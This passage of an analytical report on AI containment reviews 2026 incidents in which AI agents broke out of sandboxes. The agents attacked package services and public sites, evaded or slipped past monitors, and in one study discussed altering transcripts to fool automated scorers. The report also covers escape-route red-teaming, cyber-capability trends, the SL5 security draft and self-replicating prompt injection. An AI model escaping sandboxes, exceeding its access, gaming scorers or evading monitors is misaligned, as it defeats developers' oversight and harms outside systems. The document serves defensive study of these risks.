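Companies chose how much to disclose about these incidents. Google knew about its three cases in July but did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, on the grounds that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation found traces of OpenAI's agents on its own sites when it searched for them. Anthropic described some of its agents' activity on government and other websites without naming the sites, and two people then told *The New York Times* that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Willison has recorded all of these cases. They suggest that the number of known incidents at a company depends heavily on how hard it searches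 and how much it chooses to publish, so a low number is not evidence of a good sandbox.

Many of the models also ran without their usual safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. OpenAI found in early experiments that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. These results are a good reason not to apply the rates above to commercial products, but they are less reassuring about research inside a company, where the newest models run first and often without such protection. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

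The evidence is also limited because the agents in the test cases were trying to complete a task or get a better score. None of the published accounts describes a model copying its own weights out or starting an unmonitored copy of itself, so all of the incidents are examples of the mildest of the three failures in the first section. It is uncertain whether the same agents could have done worse, but those that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July held credentials that would have been valuable to any attacker.

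The agents would probably have been harder to detect if they had tried to hide from their developers. At OpenAI they overloaded the package service, and at AISI one set off an alarm by sending data through an anonymity network. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed altering their transcripts, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, even though the model did not try to conceal its actions.

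## Trends in attack and defence, and whether security can be built in time

A sandbox that holds this year's models may fail against next year's, so developers need to estimate how fast models are improving as attackers. AISI bases its estimate on **time horizons**. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

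AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, based its estimate on 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals for comparison, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated an estimate from METR's software engineering data.

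| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, since late 2024 | Cybersecurity | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cybersecurity | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months |

All of these estimates come from the same method, so their agreement is little evidence that the method is sound. AISI's figure at least doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

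The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. A doubling time can't be estimated from one network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results, but it doesn't extend to their success against a guarded network, because nobody was guarding this one. Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in widely used software and mobile systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

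### Where the scale runs out

In AISI's tasks, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure how much better a newer model is. Without the limit on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

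The token budget also strongly affects the result. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling rate. Agents that pool their work, as OpenAI's did in July, may together use far more tokens than any evaluator allowed.

Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after about five years. If it doubles every 8 months, it takes nearly nine. Neither date is a forecast of superhuman skill. A year-long project may depend on an idea that no sequence of one-hour tasks requires. More fundamentally, a task that no human team can do has no human completion time, so no extension of the trend can include it.

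### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they can search software before attackers see it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the seven finalists' automatic systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted (77%) and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. A year earlier, the teams had found 37%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though the systems also found 18 natural flaws.

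In September 2026, after a model in training had reached the internet, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own research environments. As quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and wrong settings in its own services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across isolation boundaries. OpenAI could then close those routes before a misaligned model used them. But the agents got out even though the company had already spent two months hardening the same environments.

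Rewriting software can remove flaws that nobody has found. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area meant for it. Most operating systems are written in C, which allows these errors. Rewriting the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent most of them. The display-code flaw that the Trail of Bits agent found in QEMU was a memory error, and so was a zero-day that GPT-6 Astra found in a widely used database. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends expanding a DARPA programme that translates C into Rust automatically. He notes that a leading laboratory's codebase can run to billions of lines, so people could not translate it all by hand. Rewriting would not have fixed OpenAI's shared credential or its DNS setting, because neither was a memory error.

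Machine-written proofs would go further, because a proof can rule out every kind of error that its specification describes. The obstacle has been the human labour required. If Heiser's estimate of how effort grows with the size of the specification is right, a proof for a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years instead of 11. If models did 99% of that work, people would have to do only about 11 person-years of it. A developer can have even a model it distrusts write the proof, because a machine checks it, but people would still have to check the specification. Nevo asks DARPA for verification methods that organizations without specialists could use, and for a programme devoted to AI systems.

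### Late patches and new code

A flaw stays dangerous until the machine's owner installs the fix. In OpenAI's September tests, its agents found a way to attack Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but had not released a new version. Users therefore remained exposed for more than half a year afterwards. The Trail of Bits agent had used two flaws of this kind.

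A published fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Britain's NCSC now tells organizations to install patches within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, approve it and coordinate its use across critical systems. An AI developer can move faster than most organizations because it controls its own sandbox and can stop the agents inside while it makes repairs. But Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

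New code brings new flaws. Suppose that a company adds k flaws a month, and that a monthly search finds and fixes a fraction f of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at

r = k(1 − f) ÷ f.

If a company's code gains 20 new flaws a month, and each month the company finds and fixes half of all the flaws present, the number left settles at 20. Finding 90% lowers that to about two. But if AI coders then write ten times as much code of the same quality, the number rises back to about 22.

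Unfixed flaws are more dangerous when an attacker needs only one of them than when an attack requires several. In DARPA's competition, 27 of the 70 planted flaws were still open at the end. An attacker with only a 10% chance of finding each one would find at least one 94% of the time. However, the Trail of Bits agent needed four flaws for its last escape, and fixing any of them would have prevented it. If defenders had a 61% chance of fixing each flaw, as in the competition, and each fix were independent, all four flaws would remain open only about 2% of the time. But a large system may contain hundreds of possible chains of flaws, and an attacker needs only one chain to work.

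For AI control, the relevant contest is between the developer's red team and the model in the sandbox. The developer has to test the sandbox with existing models and then train a stronger one inside it. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July incident, told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if a developer does nothing else, because agents will be much more capable in six months. At AISI's two rates, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in that period. Her argument applies most to defences that rely on finding and fixing flaws, since a missing network connection does not become easier to cross as models improve. Cotra wants common rules for developers and a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat, so that sandboxes have fewer attacks to withstand.

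### A standard for 2028 or 2029

The most ambitious attempt to build such durable defences is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a plan for reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies, published a preliminary draft in March. It wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce, which take years to prepare.

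The network has no connection to the outside. Within it, the machines that can read protected weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit on bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Research agents run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined physical or virtual machines.

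This arrangement addresses two problems from earlier sections. An agent that escapes from its virtual machine, as one did in the Trail of Bits trial, would reach other machines on the isolated network but not the internet. It also could not start an unmonitored copy in the ordinary way, because its code is unsigned and the weights are in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues admit that an attacker might combine several authorized operations to extract data that no single operation would release, and that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

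The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have shielding against radio emissions, controlled double-door entrances, and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. The processors need changes too. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself even when that computer is compromised. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so laboratories have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

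Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. In 2025, Nevo thought that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubted that companies would pay for them, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone slows down.

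SL5 security may not be in place by the time it is needed. Thiergart and colleagues intend the standard mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might autonomously build its successor in as little as one to two years. If automated researchers arrive in mid-2028, a company that could begin switching to SL5 at the end of that year would finish in mid-2029, a year late. If preparations took until the end of 2029, it would finish two years late. The company could wait to use the researchers until the switch was complete, but a pause of one or two years would be much harder to sustain than OpenAI's training pause in September, which lasted 11 days.

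Both forecasts come from companies that are building these systems and have commercial reasons to sound confident. If highly automated research takes until the mid-2030s, the Task Force has years to spare. Even so, preparing too late is a worse mistake than spending money on shielded buildings before they are needed, because a company can't make up the lost construction time.

### Attackers that SL5 does not describe

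SL5 is a level of protection against human attackers. The attacker in the draft is equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. If the operation took three years, that would be 3,000 person-years of work. The AI workforce in Shlegeris's scenario, equivalent to 6 million people, could do as much thinking in under four and a half hours. A superhuman attacker might also notice things that none of the draft's 1,000 human experts would.

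Another difference is that a state has to get in, while the model already works inside and may have written some of the code that people are asked to sign. Vetting doesn't apply to the model, and human review of signed code depends on how well reviewers can recognize a well-hidden flaw. But a state can send burglars or tap a cable, and a model would need a person to do either. The lack of a network connection and the bandwidth limit should therefore hold up better against a superhuman model than the measures that rely on human judgment. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states and against misaligned models to overlap substantially, but they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions of their draft.

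### The price of isolation

An agent with no connections is safer but less useful. OpenAI says that its stricter research environments have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its frontier models now practise browsing, searching and using applications on a stored copy of the web, and no longer have live access during this training. A stored copy goes out of date and can't respond to actions its makers did not foresee. Models trained on it may therefore be less prepared for the live sites that customers want them to use.

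Software packages raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent's typical task takes one hour, but one task in ten needs a package that the internal collection lacks, and staff take 24 hours to check and import it. The average task then takes 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.4 hours. The agent may be able to work on something else while it waits, but if it has to finish its tasks in order, it is less than a third as fast as before. Agents that are cut off from one another also lose the benefit of what the others have already worked out.

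Isolation can weaken security by delaying software updates. These have to pass the same checks as any other software, so known flaws may stay unpatched longer inside an isolated network than outside. The limit on bandwidth also hampers training spread over several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that staff might carry each day's training updates between sites on encrypted drives.

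These drawbacks create pressure to reopen connections one at a time. OpenAI's package service was one such connection, allowed for convenience, and it became the way out in July. Dividing work by the access it needs would reduce the pressure. Agents that need the live web could run on machines that hold nothing valuable, while agents that work near the weights would have no web access. A company would still have to decide how to handle tasks that need both.

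### Harm through permitted channels

Isolating a model during training does not control what happens after release, when agents read and write emails, web pages and code as part of their work. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether sandboxing is sufficient and points to evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on **self-replicating prompt injections**. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads. A self-replicating one also gets the model to copy the instruction into what it writes, where other models may read it. Green notes that nobody has yet seen one outside tests.

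Such an instruction can travel from agent to agent without any of them leaving its sandbox. Each agent only reads what it may read and writes where it may write. Whether the instruction spreads depends on

R = number of agents that read each copy × share of readers that pass it on.

If 20 agents read each copy of the instructions and 10% of them pass it on, R is 2, and the tenth round of copying reaches about 1,000 agents. If only 4% pass it on, R is 0.8, and the spread stops after about five agents on average. A developer can therefore stop the spread without perfectly resistant models, either by training them to ignore such instructions more often or by limiting how many agents read one another's output.

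This harm falls under P(harm | infrastructure holds) in the first section's bound, so a stronger sandbox would not reduce it. Monitoring might, because the message passes through channels that the developer can record. But the monitor has to recognize a harmful instruction among millions of ordinary sentences, and a capable model could word it innocuously. The SL5 draft calls for holding all incoming data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's detection methods are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

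### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI has published the most about its plans, largely because of its incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced changes to security and monitoring on 26 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these proved insufficient within a month, when a model again reached the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline training environments, several layers of isolation, and the attacks by the company's own agents, some of which escaped from hardened virtual machines. Training had already resumed on 1 October, three weeks before OpenAI published this description of its new defences.

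OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or routes on which the monitors noticed the agents but did not stop them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now halts a process if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and under this rule they would have begun about five hours earlier. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff understood the alert correctly and still saw no need to stop the test.

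The company has also closed the gap in coverage it admitted to. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

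Other companies' commitments are harder to compare. Nevo found in 2025 that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitment for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism, and that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop a disloyal employee, and Google now assumes that an untrusted agent may act like one. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind have since contributed to the SL5 draft, but the contributors it names do not necessarily endorse it, and their companies have not committed to building what it describes by virtue of those contributions. OpenAI could make its claims easier to believe, with little effort, by letting METR and Redwood repeat the attacks that worked.
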